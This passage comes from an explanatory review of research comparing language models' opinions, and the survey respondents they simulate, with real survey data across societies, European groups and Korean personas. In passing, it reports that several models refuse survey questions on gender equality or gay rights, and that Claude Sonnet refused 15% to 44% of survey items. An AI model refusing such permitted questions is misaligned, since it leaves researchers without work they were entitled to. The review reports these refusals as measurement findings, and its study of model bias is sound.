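Eriksson and colleagues therefore also compared the estimates with the survey averages across societies for each scenario separately. The estimated differences between societies were only 43% to 49% of the measured size, or 47% to 54% after a correction for sampling noise in the survey. The correlation across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after a similar correction. So the models underestimated the differences between societies and often misjudged which societies were stricter.

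Although the models understated the differences between societies, they exaggerated how much people in each society distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Within a society, the models' ratings of different scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the respondents' averages, so the compression was not due to a general tendency to give middling numbers.

GPT-5's advantage over individuals also shrank. It had come closer to the average than 99% of the American participants in the earlier study. Across the 90 societies, it came closer than 55% of respondents on average, ranging from 5% in one society to 94% in another. The average was 46% for GPT-5.4, 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this comes from calibration, since all four models rated behaviours as less acceptable than the respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. A model can make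 that kind of error and still accurately estimate how societies differ.

The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of the respondents in a society were students. But students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised the correlation across societies only slightly, from 0.28 with the general prompt to 0.30.

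The average correlation was low, but it varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models. Respondents had also said why someone might object to each behaviour, and the models did best when the objection was that it was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless. The partial correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54, controlling for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues found this link with GPT-5, then confirmed it with the three other models in a preregistered test.

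The researchers' tentative explanation is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so models have more to learn from. With only 15 behaviours, alternatives are hard to rule out. A model could also do well on kissing by relying on countries' reputations as prudish or permissive. But relying on stereotypes should exaggerate the differences between countries, and each model understated them in 83% to 93% of the scenarios.

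The main prompts were in English, which may have kept the models from using what they had learned in other languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using a language used in the local survey. The correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the compression shrank by 22% to 69%.

Larger differences were not always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 41% of the measured spread to 82%, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes the comparison between them particularly clean. No model recovered the measured differences between the two societies, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

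Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. When the ratings given without a named society were compared with the survey averages instead, the United States was only between the 4th and the 24th closest of the 90 societies. Someone who asks about good manners without mentioning a country may thus get an answer that resembles what the model would say about the United States but isn't especially accurate for Americans.

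### Groups within European countries

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Imam founded Bineric AI, an Oslo company that sells simulations of how populations respond to changes such as a metro closure. The paper presents the company's own model and compares it with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

The models received the national result for a survey question and estimated the result for one group, such as an age band or an education level. Imam drew 400 such group results at random from recent opinion surveys. They contained 382 differences from the national figure larger than sampling noise. Depending on the model and the prompt, the Claude models scored 79% to 83% on the direction of these differences, with half credit for the 14% to 20% of figures they left exactly at the national level. When they moved a figure, they moved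 it in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

Guessing would score 50%, but a statistical formula that ignores what the question is about scores 77%. It adjusts the national figure by each group's usual departure from it, learned from earlier questions with the same answer format. Most of the Claude models' success could therefore be achieved without understanding the question, and the models add somewhere between 2 and 6 percentage points on this measure. The test also contains fewer separate judgements than it appears to, because Imam counts each answer option separately. If a group says "yes" more often than the nation and "no" less often, one correct judgement counts twice.

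Direction does not measure size, for which the distribution gap is more useful. On the same 400 results, the Claude models had an average gap of 6.1 to 6.2 points, compared with 6.8 for the formula. Their gap was smaller, at 3.7 to 3.9 points, on 2,145 later results, mostly for questions also asked in earlier survey waves. That was about a quarter less than the 5.1 points from repeating the national figure. Adding the group's last published difference from the national figure to the new national figure did nearly as well as the models, with a gap of just over 4 points.

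Imam does not name the surveys used in training or release the company's model, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the work. The commercial interest is less of a worry for the Claude results than for those of the company's own model, since Imam had no obvious reason to overstate a competitor's performance. It seems safe to conclude that current models can estimate some of the differences between European groups, but not that they do so much better than a table of past surveys would.

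### Why the results differ

A correlation of 0.3 and a success rate of 80% are hard to compare directly. If estimates and survey averages follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, an estimate falls on the correct side of the average with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. By this rough conversion, the correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 in the 90-society study correspond to getting the direction right 57% to 61% of the time, so the European result is much better.

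Imam counted only differences that exceeded sampling noise, while the correlations include societies that barely differ from the world average. The direction of a large difference is easier to predict. For a society 1.5 standard deviations from the average, the probability of predicting the correct direction is Φ(1.5r/√(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlations here give probabilities of 64% to 70%, so the size of the differences could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

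For kissing, GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 gives 88% under the same formula, which is at least as good as the European result. This suggests that the subject of the question matters a great deal. Opinion surveys tend to ask about things that people debate in public, and pollsters routinely publish the answers by age, sex and education. But few people have written about whether Algerians mind talking in a given place more than Saudis do.

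Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared whole countries, as Eriksson and colleagues did, but on much-studied values, which makes their study a useful check. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate how people in 40 countries answer ten World Values Survey questions. They then placed the estimates on the Inglehart–Welzel map, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models placed countries an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed positions, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country.

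Compression was also much rarer. Daryani and colleagues compared four models on two axes and found it in three of the eight cases. The strongest case was Claude on the traditional–secular axis, where countries were 65% as spread out as in the survey.

The map is an easier test than the 150 scenarios for two reasons. Each axis averages several questions, so errors on single questions can cancel out. Social scientists have also published and discussed the map for decades, so a model may be recalling a country's position rather than inferring it from what it has learned about the people there. Change over time seems harder to estimate. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the typical movement. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression.

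The European result may partly reflect the region, since models have seen so much text from rich, well-connected countries. Powdthavee and Geiger had four fairly small models estimate, for each of 125 countries, how willing people thought others were to pay for climate action. The errors were larger in poorer countries and in those with less internet access, but internet access explained only 8% to 24% of the variation in the errors, depending on the model.

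In the 90-society study, errors were also smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But most of this link, and for some models all of it, disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. The models reproduced 18% to 29% of Western societies' departures from the world average, compared with 26% to 44% for Asian societies. On the values map, Iran was placed most accurately and Thailand least. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were also among the five worst, though none of those three is poor or short of internet access. So region probably affects accuracy, but it is a weak explanation for the difference between 60% and 80%.

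Imam's prompts gave the models the correct national figure, and the models only had to adjust it up or down for groups such as younger or less educated people. In the 90-society study, the models had to produce each figure from the name of the society.

In the climate study, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points when it was given only a country's name. Adding the share of people in that country who were actually willing to pay reduced the error to 5.4 points. When Powdthavee and Geiger supplied all the country data but attached the wrong country names, the errors changed by less than a point. The model was then mostly reasoning from the supplied numbers, so its accuracy is little evidence of what it had learned about each country. None of these studies gave a model the world average for an everyday norm and asked only how one society differs from it.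 That test would show how much of the European advantage comes from the starting figure.

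## Models asked for their own answers

A model's own answer to a question such as whether divorce is justifiable can't be right or wrong, so researchers compare it with people's answers to see whose it resembles. Two datasets from 2023 provided a way to do this, and later studies have reused their questions and scores.

### From American groups to world opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel and the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats and people over 65. They gave the models each question without assigning them an identity and recorded the probability of each option letter. They used these probabilities, excluding the option to refuse, as the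 model's response distribution.

They scored the match between two distributions as 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, and averaged the scores over the questions. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. A model's "representativeness" is its score against the whole public.

By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The untuned models, trained only to predict text, were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. The latest of these, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative.

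But the untuned models scored 0.77 to 0.82 with all five ideological groups, so even liberals were further from text-davinci-003 than from the untuned models. This is probably mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of the probability on one option. In the ten-question example, where the score is 1 minus the distribution gap, a model that always gives the majority answer would score 0.73, while one that answers by coin toss would score 0.77. A model can therefore become less representative by becoming more certain, even if its most likely answer to every question stays the same.

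Santurkar and colleagues tested this by sharpening each group's distribution towards its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. This is good early evidence of majority mimicry, though of majorities within particular groups, not the nation. Which group the model matched also depended on the topic, as it was closer to conservatives on religion.

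The second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, extended the comparison to other countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one of Anthropic's models 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options and a country's response distribution. The model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages.

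Here too, the model often favored one answer much more heavily than people did. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. A country score averages over such cases, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that it also ignores variation within each country.

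Later researchers covered more models and countries, and many changed how they obtained the answers. The probabilities that models assign to answer options can be poorly calibrated, and some companies don't reveal them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, instead showed models five examples of the format and had them write out a percentage for each option. They used 144 World Values Survey questions, 66 countries and the same score as the OpinionQA study. GPT-5 scored highest of the eight models, averaging 0.86.

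That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Liu and colleagues provide one for DeepSeek-R1. They compared each country's answers with the model's and with the average distribution across all countries. Most countries were closer to the average than to the model. The model matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. It matched Myanmar, Egypt and Libya particularly badly. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its model was no closer to Chinese opinion than several American models were.

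Prompts in a country's own language raised the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons, a larger share than in the 2023 study. The gains were uneven. When the prompt named no country, writing it in Chinese raised GPT-5's score for China from 0.835 to 0.860, but writing it in German did not improve the model's score for Germany.

Asking for percentages also makes it less clear which question the model is answering. Nobody holds an opinion that is 31% "strongly agree", so a model may well treat the prompt as a request to estimate what people think. Part of the apparent progress since 2023 could therefore come from a change of task.

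### Matching individual Europeans

Wightman and colleagues compared each model's single answer to a question with the answers of individual respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral each question 20 times and let them reply in their own words. They then extracted a number from each reply and used each model's most common number as its answer.

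The similarity between a person p and a model m on one question is 1 − |aₚ − aₘ|/R, where aₚ and aₘ are their answers and R is the number of options. The score can't reach 0, because two answers differ by at most R − 1, but this hardly affects the comparisons. Each respondent's score for a model is the average over the questions that every model answered. A model's overall score is the average of these scores over all respondents, and it ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

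These overall scores are a poor measure of how widely people share a model's views, because the formula gives higher scores to answers near the middle of the scale. If people are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76, and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. The two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tend to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores don't mean much.

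The differences between groups of people are more informative because they held when the researchers resampled both the respondents and the models' answers. Averaged over the ten models, people who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest. Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. White-collar workers scored higher than others. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the lowest-scoring religious group, and non-religious people scored higher than religious people. Women scored 0.010 higher than men.

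The widest gap, 0.090, was between Sweden and Bulgaria. Even this is less than half a step per question on a five-point scale. But the direction is consistent, and small differences on every question could add up for someone who regularly asks a model for advice.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights account for some of the religious differences, because most models either refuse these questions or answer in favour of equal rights. Some groups may also score lower with a model that gives moderate answers because they choose more extreme ones. The researchers tested this with a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint, but it could not reproduce the main pattern. A hypothetical model that always gives the most common European answer would better test whether models mimic the majority. If better-educated people also scored higher with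 that model, their advantage might only mean that their views are more typical.

Country alone explained 7% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% to 22% for the other models. The 15 social traits explained a similar amount or less. Together, country and traits explained 28% to 43%, depending on the model, so most of the variation was between people who live in the same country and have similar traits. Reweighting the samples to give every country the same social make-up barely reduced the differences between countries.

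For most models, country explained much less when Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of adventure or tradition. The full set also includes views on climate change, gay rights and European unification, which probably depend more on a country's politics and media.

Keeping only the most common of 20 replies also hides how much the models varied. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%, and about a quarter of its replies differed from its most common answer. A model that answers 3 eleven times and 5 nine times gets the same score as one that always answers 3. This simplifies the comparison with individuals, but the scores can't show whether a model's replies vary as much as people's.

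### Dilemmas that divide people

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did keep the variation. They collected personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether it was acceptable. To reduce the risk of testing models on memorised posts, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only the 7% that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each. Ten models judged every dilemma as many times as people had and gave reasons.

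The distribution gap measures how much a model's verdicts on a dilemma differ from people's. The gap was small where more than 90% of people agreed, but it averaged about 0.34 for the GPT models where people were almost evenly divided. On these divided dilemmas, even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

Some of this increase is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.50 when they are split evenly. Sampling noise also adds more to the gap when people are divided. With 32 verdicts from people and 32 from the model, even a model whose probabilities exactly matched people's would show an average gap of about 0.04 at 95% agreement and 0.10 at an even split. A gap of 0.34 is far too large to be noise, but smaller than a model would show if it always gave the same verdict.

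The models did less well on average over all dilemmas. Among single models, the GPT models had the smallest gap, at 0.25, followed by the Claude models at 0.28. Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into levels of agreement from 50% to 100% and got groups of almost equal size. If agreement is spread evenly over that range, always giving the majority verdict would also produce an average gap of about 0.25, and so would a coin toss. Pooling the verdicts of different models reduced the gap only to 0.22.

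The models' pattern is closer to the majority rule than to the coin toss, which would do best on divided cases and worst on clear ones. But copying the majority can't fully explain it, because an evenly divided dilemma has no majority to copy. Answering "acceptable" there more likely reflects a general leniency towards the person telling the story.

The models' reasons differed from people's more than their verdicts did. Russo and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find the values mentioned in each explanation, and grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values were in both lists, so the models mostly drew on the same common values as people, but relied on them much more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of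 people's.

On a scale where 0 means that all the reasons given for a dilemma mention the same value and 1 means an even spread, people averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46, a much smaller difference than in the top-ten shares. The comparison is also between ten models and a large number of commenters, each with their own way of writing, and one person who explained 1,618 verdicts would presumably repeat themselves too. Reddit users who choose to comment on strangers' conduct are also not a representative sample of any population.

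### Answers outside the range of national averages

Two studies from 2026 found models whose views were much less common than they would be if the models simply gave the majority answer.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4 five times each, telling it to choose the option that best represented its view. Of the 47 questions with at least two usable answers, 40 got the same answer every time. On 31 of the 47, Claude's position was outside the range of national averages from 90 countries. It answered that homosexuality and sex before marriage are always justifiable and that the death penalty never is, and it objected to none of the groups the survey lists as possible neighbours.

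Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds. No country's average is that extreme, but many individuals do hold them. The highest national average for the acceptance of homosexuality was 9.02 out of 10, which is only possible if a great many people answer 9 or 10. An average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone gives that answer, so a model that consistently picks an end point always falls outside the range of national averages. On a two-option question, such as whether one would object to drug addicts as neighbours, both options are end points, so any consistent answer falls outside the range. A rule that returned the most common Danish answer to each question would probably also look more extreme than any country.

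The countries where few people share Claude's answers are more informative. In the country that least accepted homosexuality, the average was 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 10. At most 1.3% of people there could have answered 10, as Claude did, and only if everyone else answered 1. In the country that most accepted the death penalty, at most 31% could have agreed with Claude that it is never justifiable. Claude therefore can't be repeating a view that the majority holds in every country.

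Claude doesn't seem to be repeating the American majority either. Its answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), while the United States came 14th at 0.77. The exact ranking is uncertain with only 52 questions, but the correlations with Pakistan and Libya were much lower, below 0.3. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree, so Claude might look far more ordinary on questions about family or honesty.

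In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested many more models, 106 in total, on 242 World Values Survey questions in 625 situations that combined different economic conditions, social norms, risks and hierarchies. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten types of values, did the same for about 95,000 survey respondents, and sorted those respondents into five profiles.

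The most common profile covers 37.1% of respondents, and the rarest covers 10.5%. People with the rarest profile score high on stimulation, power and self-direction, meaning they value novelty, influence and independence. The paper lists 12 closed models individually, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine of them were closest to this profile, compared with one of the ten open models. None of the 22 models was closest to the most common profile.

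A model can still be far from the human profile nearest to it. The closed models were on average almost twice as far from the human average as people typically are from each other. They also only partly matched the rare profile, since none had power among its top three values. Most had stimulation at or near the top, often with self-direction or hedonism.

The survey respondents answered without seeing any of the 625 situations given to the models, so the situations themselves may have moved the models' answers away from people's. Zhang and colleagues also chose which survey questions count towards which values, and a different choice could change which profile is nearest. Their finding that models are less varied than any nation is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the spread of a model's answers across situations with disagreement among people, which is a different kind of variation.

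A model that takes the minority side is evidence against majority mimicry. Distance from the average isn't enough, since always giving the majority answer also puts a model far from the average of a divided population. Claude takes the minority side in many countries on questions about sexuality. The closed models also resemble a profile that only one in ten people have, which suggests that taking the minority side may be more general.

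Both studies therefore count against the idea that models repeat what most people in the world think, but they don't rule out that models copy the majority view of a narrower group. That group may be educated, well-off and less religious people, since tuned models were often closest to them in the results from OpinionQA and the European Social Survey. A model that copied this group's usual opinions would look unusual in a worldwide survey, even if its answers were conventional at a university in northern Europe.

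### Defaults and knowledge

Developers also choose some of these positions. According to Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, a written constitution outlines the values the company wants Claude to reflect. Pourdavood considers training on this constitution the likely source of Claude's positions but notes that the training text and human feedback may also contribute. He had no version of Claude trained without the constitution for comparison.

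Own-answer tests work well for measuring such defaults, the positions a model takes when nobody tells it whose view to give. In his study, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet, with a correlation of 0.96. Sonnet refused 15% of the time when instructed to complete a survey and 44% of the time without that instruction. On the 33 questions it answered under both conditions, its answers were almost identical, though other changes of wording can matter more.

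The defaults also appeared in advice. Pourdavood rewrote the survey questions as personal problems. In one, a father's relatives want him to condemn his gay son. He sent each problem with no location and then with a sentence saying the user was writing from one of 12 countries. Claude itself rated which survey answer each piece of advice implied, and a human coder who checked 40 of these ratings agreed closely.

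Naming a country changed the rating in only 25% of the cases with national averages. When the rating did change, it moved towards that country's average 60% of the time. In just 3.5% of its replies, Claude told users that the answer depended on their own culture or values. It was most direct on gender and family, where it gave a clear recommendation in 80% of its replies. This is useful for someone in Egypt or Nigeria to know, whatever Claude may have learned about opinion there.

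Asking a model for its own answer doesn't test whether it knows how people in a given country answer. A model can say that homosexuality is always justifiable whether or not it knows how Egyptians answer. The question doesn't require the model to use what it knows about other people, so a default answer far from public opinion is not evidence of ignorance.

Changing the question often reveals associations that a model's default answer doesn't. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure was 73.9%. About 31% of both Americans and Russians chose that answer, so 0.8% was far too low for either country and 73.9% was far too high for Russia. The model evidently had an exaggerated association between Russia and conservative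 views, which couldn't be seen in its own answer. Naming the country worked much better with the newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested.

Agreement is just as ambiguous, because a model that a developer trains to support equal rights will side with most Swedes on many questions even if it has learned nothing about Sweden. The same model would score lower if Swedish opinion moved away from the developer's values, and higher in a country that came to share them.

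A higher score on OpinionQA is not always better. Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching a group more closely could mean matching its racist views, and that no model can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They offer the benchmark as a way to find out whose opinions a model expresses, and advise developers not to treat it as a target.

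## Models asked to play respondents: does disagreement survive?

A silicon sample could replace a survey at a fraction of the cost, but only if its simulated respondents disagree with each other as much as real people do.

### How researchers make a silicon sample

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a set of traits, usually by copying the age, sex, education, income and so on of each respondent in a real survey.
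2. They turn each set into a persona. One might be a married 52-year-old white woman with a bachelor's degree and an income of $80,000, who is a registered Republican and regularly follows politics.
3. They send the persona to the model with a survey question and its answer options, and record which option the model picks.
4. They repeat this for every persona, add up the answers and compare the shares with those in the survey.

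Researchers without individual records can draw the traits from population statistics. If they draw each trait separately, though, the sample may have the right numbers of pensioners and graduates but too many pensioners with degrees.

Most of the disagreement can disappear in the third step. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 70% of one group and 54% of the other say yes, so 62% say yes overall. The variance of the answers is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356, which is the sum of the average variance within the groups (0.2292) and the variance between them (0.0064). So 97% of the disagreement is among people in the same group. If every simulated respondent gives the most likely answer for its group, they all say yes.

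Now suppose the groups are at 70% and 40%. The same rule puts them at 100% and 0%. The overall share is only 5 points off, at 50% instead of 55%, but the difference between the groups grows from 30 points to 100. So always giving the most likely answer can produce unanimity on one question and exaggerate group differences on another, while some of the totals stay close to correct.

Users can partly control how much a model's answers vary through the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters into its choice of words. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. A higher temperature brings back disagreement only if the model already gives minority answers a substantial probability. Tuned models may not, and one in the OpinionQA study typically put over 99% of the probability on a single option.

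### From close matches to missing variation

The method became popular through *Out of one, many* by Argyle and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The simulated respondents' votes in recent presidential elections closely matched the real ones. The paper proposed the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the relationships between people's ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds. This standard is demanding because a model could get every total right and still get those relationships wrong.

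Voting is a favourable case, however, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. Once a persona includes party and ideology, the people who fit it mostly vote the same way, so there is little disagreement for a model to reproduce.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) used the same election survey for questions that leave more room for individual differences. For each of 7,530 respondents from 2016 and 2020, they gave ChatGPT 3.5 ten of the person's traits, including party and ideology, and had it play that person 30 times. Each simulated respondent rated groups such as Muslims, immigrants and the Democratic Party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

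The model ranked the groups in much the same order as real people did, and all of its averages were within one standard deviation of the human ones. Being within one standard deviation is a lenient test, because a standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. Two averages can be much less than one standard deviation apart and still differ by many points.

The simulated answers varied much less than real ones. Bisbee and colleagues measured how much more warmly partisans feel towards their own side than towards the other. The standard deviation was 31.4 points among real partisans and 16.1 among simulated ones. Simulated partisans were also more extreme on average. For instance, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. Errors of this kind were 10 to 20 points.

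Algorithmic fidelity was weaker still. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how each rating changes with one trait when the other traits stay the same. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly between the simulated and the real data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about 15% of the time.

The results also depended on the prompt and the date. Leaving party and ideology out of the prompt greatly increased the errors for politically charged groups. When Bisbee and colleagues sent the same prompt in April and July 2023, the July answers were less extreme, probably because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

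Newer samples can be more stable without being more accurate. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with 21 datasets generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a summary on the research group's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the silicon samples could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's. Three weeks is short, and commercial models change over months, but the result shows why repeating a simulation is a poor way to check its accuracy.

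### Digital twins

Telling the model more about each person might make its personas less alike. A digital twin is a simulated respondent modelled on a particular person. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports a Pew Research Center experiment on whether digital twins can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

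In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, Smith found that the twins also tended to portray some answers as nearly universal and to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. The first error hides disagreement and the second inflates it, but both would follow if twins with similar profiles tended to give the same, most likely answer, as in the example with two groups. The twins would then look unanimous on questions where every group leans the same way, and would exaggerate the division between groups that lean in different directions.

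The larger errors for Republicans are less surprising given the OpinionQA results, in which OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals. Pew's findings suggest both a bias of that kind, which would shift a group's average, and too little spread, which would distort the answers of every group.

*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), published in Science News the same month, describes a study with a similar result, in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. More detailed profiles may well help, but they haven't made twins a substitute for asking the people themselves.

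The polling company Verasight has run several tests of silicon samples. In the first, described in its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the samples came within four percentage points of the overall survey results on frequently asked political questions. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Part of this is noise in the human survey, since the 95% margin of error for a subgroup of 50 people is about 14 points either way. But this noise is unlikely to explain an average error of 10 points across subgroups of all sizes.

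For its fourth study, Verasight tried to build the best simulation it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that silicon samples can recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but fail on almost everything else.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. Pew also has a stake, because it considers talking to the public essential to measuring opinion. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Both organizations' results still deserve some weight, because university researchers who don't sell surveys have found the same kinds of error.

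### Simulated Koreans

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) worked with current models and a population outside the United States. They took 640 fictional Koreans, each with a written life story, from an existing collection of personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol played them all at temperature zero, with its reasoning mode off, and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The questions came from two national surveys, one about the environment with 3,008 respondents and one about the low birth rate with 2,800.

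The table shows the percentage choosing the first of the two positions. The last two columns show the results when the team reduced the persona to the four traits or removed it.

| Position (and alternative) | Koreans | Full personas | Four traits only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth (growth first) | 68 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Stronger penalties (voluntary efforts) | 54 | 43 | 38 | 18 |
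| Preparing for floods and heat (changing energy sources) | 70 | 97 | 89 | 1 |
| Renewable energy technology (recycling technology) | 51 | 12 | 76 | 100 |
| Flexible work for parents (higher parental-leave pay) | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare support (better curriculum) | 58 | 79 | 90 | 100 |
| Tax benefits for families (cash) | 56 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Easier housing loans (special housing provisions) | 53 | 98 | 97 | 49 |

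The full personas took the majority side on five of the eight questions, one more than expected from coin tosses. Their mean distribution gap was 31 points. On average, the more popular answer among Koreans had 59% support, while the more popular answer among personas had 87%. Two randomly chosen Koreans would agree on 52% of the questions on average, compared with 81% for two personas.

Koreans are split almost evenly on several of these questions, so picking the wrong side is an understandable error. The lack of dissent among the simulated respondents is a more serious one. Splitting every question 50–50 would give a mean gap of only 9 points.

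Mimicking the majority is at most part of the explanation, because on three questions most personas chose the minority position. For example, 89% of personas preferred cash to tax benefits, while 56% of Koreans preferred tax benefits.

The personas also often moved the whole sample without dividing it. GPT-6 Sol put preparing for floods and heat first in 1% of its answers with no persona and in 97% with full personas. On climate technology, the share fell from 100% to 76% with the four traits and to 12% with the life stories as well, so the added detail made the simulation less accurate there. Over all eight questions, the life stories made practically no difference to the mean gap, which was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four traits and 31 with the full personas.

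The remaining dissenters also belonged to the wrong groups. The team made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as whether women or men favour a position more. The personas got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. They did no better on the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than 5 points, with 14 right and 19 reversed. For instance, personas over 60 were the least likely to support stronger penalties, but real Koreans over 60 supported them slightly more than those in their twenties did. The models got most of the directions right in Imam's European estimation task, where they started from the national figure.

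One objection to these comparisons is that the Koreans ranked their first and second choices from up to nine options, while the personas chose between two. The Koreans' percentages in the table are converted from those rankings. Jang, Min and colleagues therefore also gave the personas the original questionnaire. On the seven questions that allow a comparison, the gap was 31 points with the original questionnaire and 29 with the two-way choice.

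The original questionnaire also gives the most direct evidence of how much answers vary within a group. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, not much more than the 4.8% expected if each picked two of seven options at random. Two GPT-6 Sol personas with the same traits matched 46% to 47% of the time, even though their life stories differed. For the older GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 51% to 93%, depending on the question.

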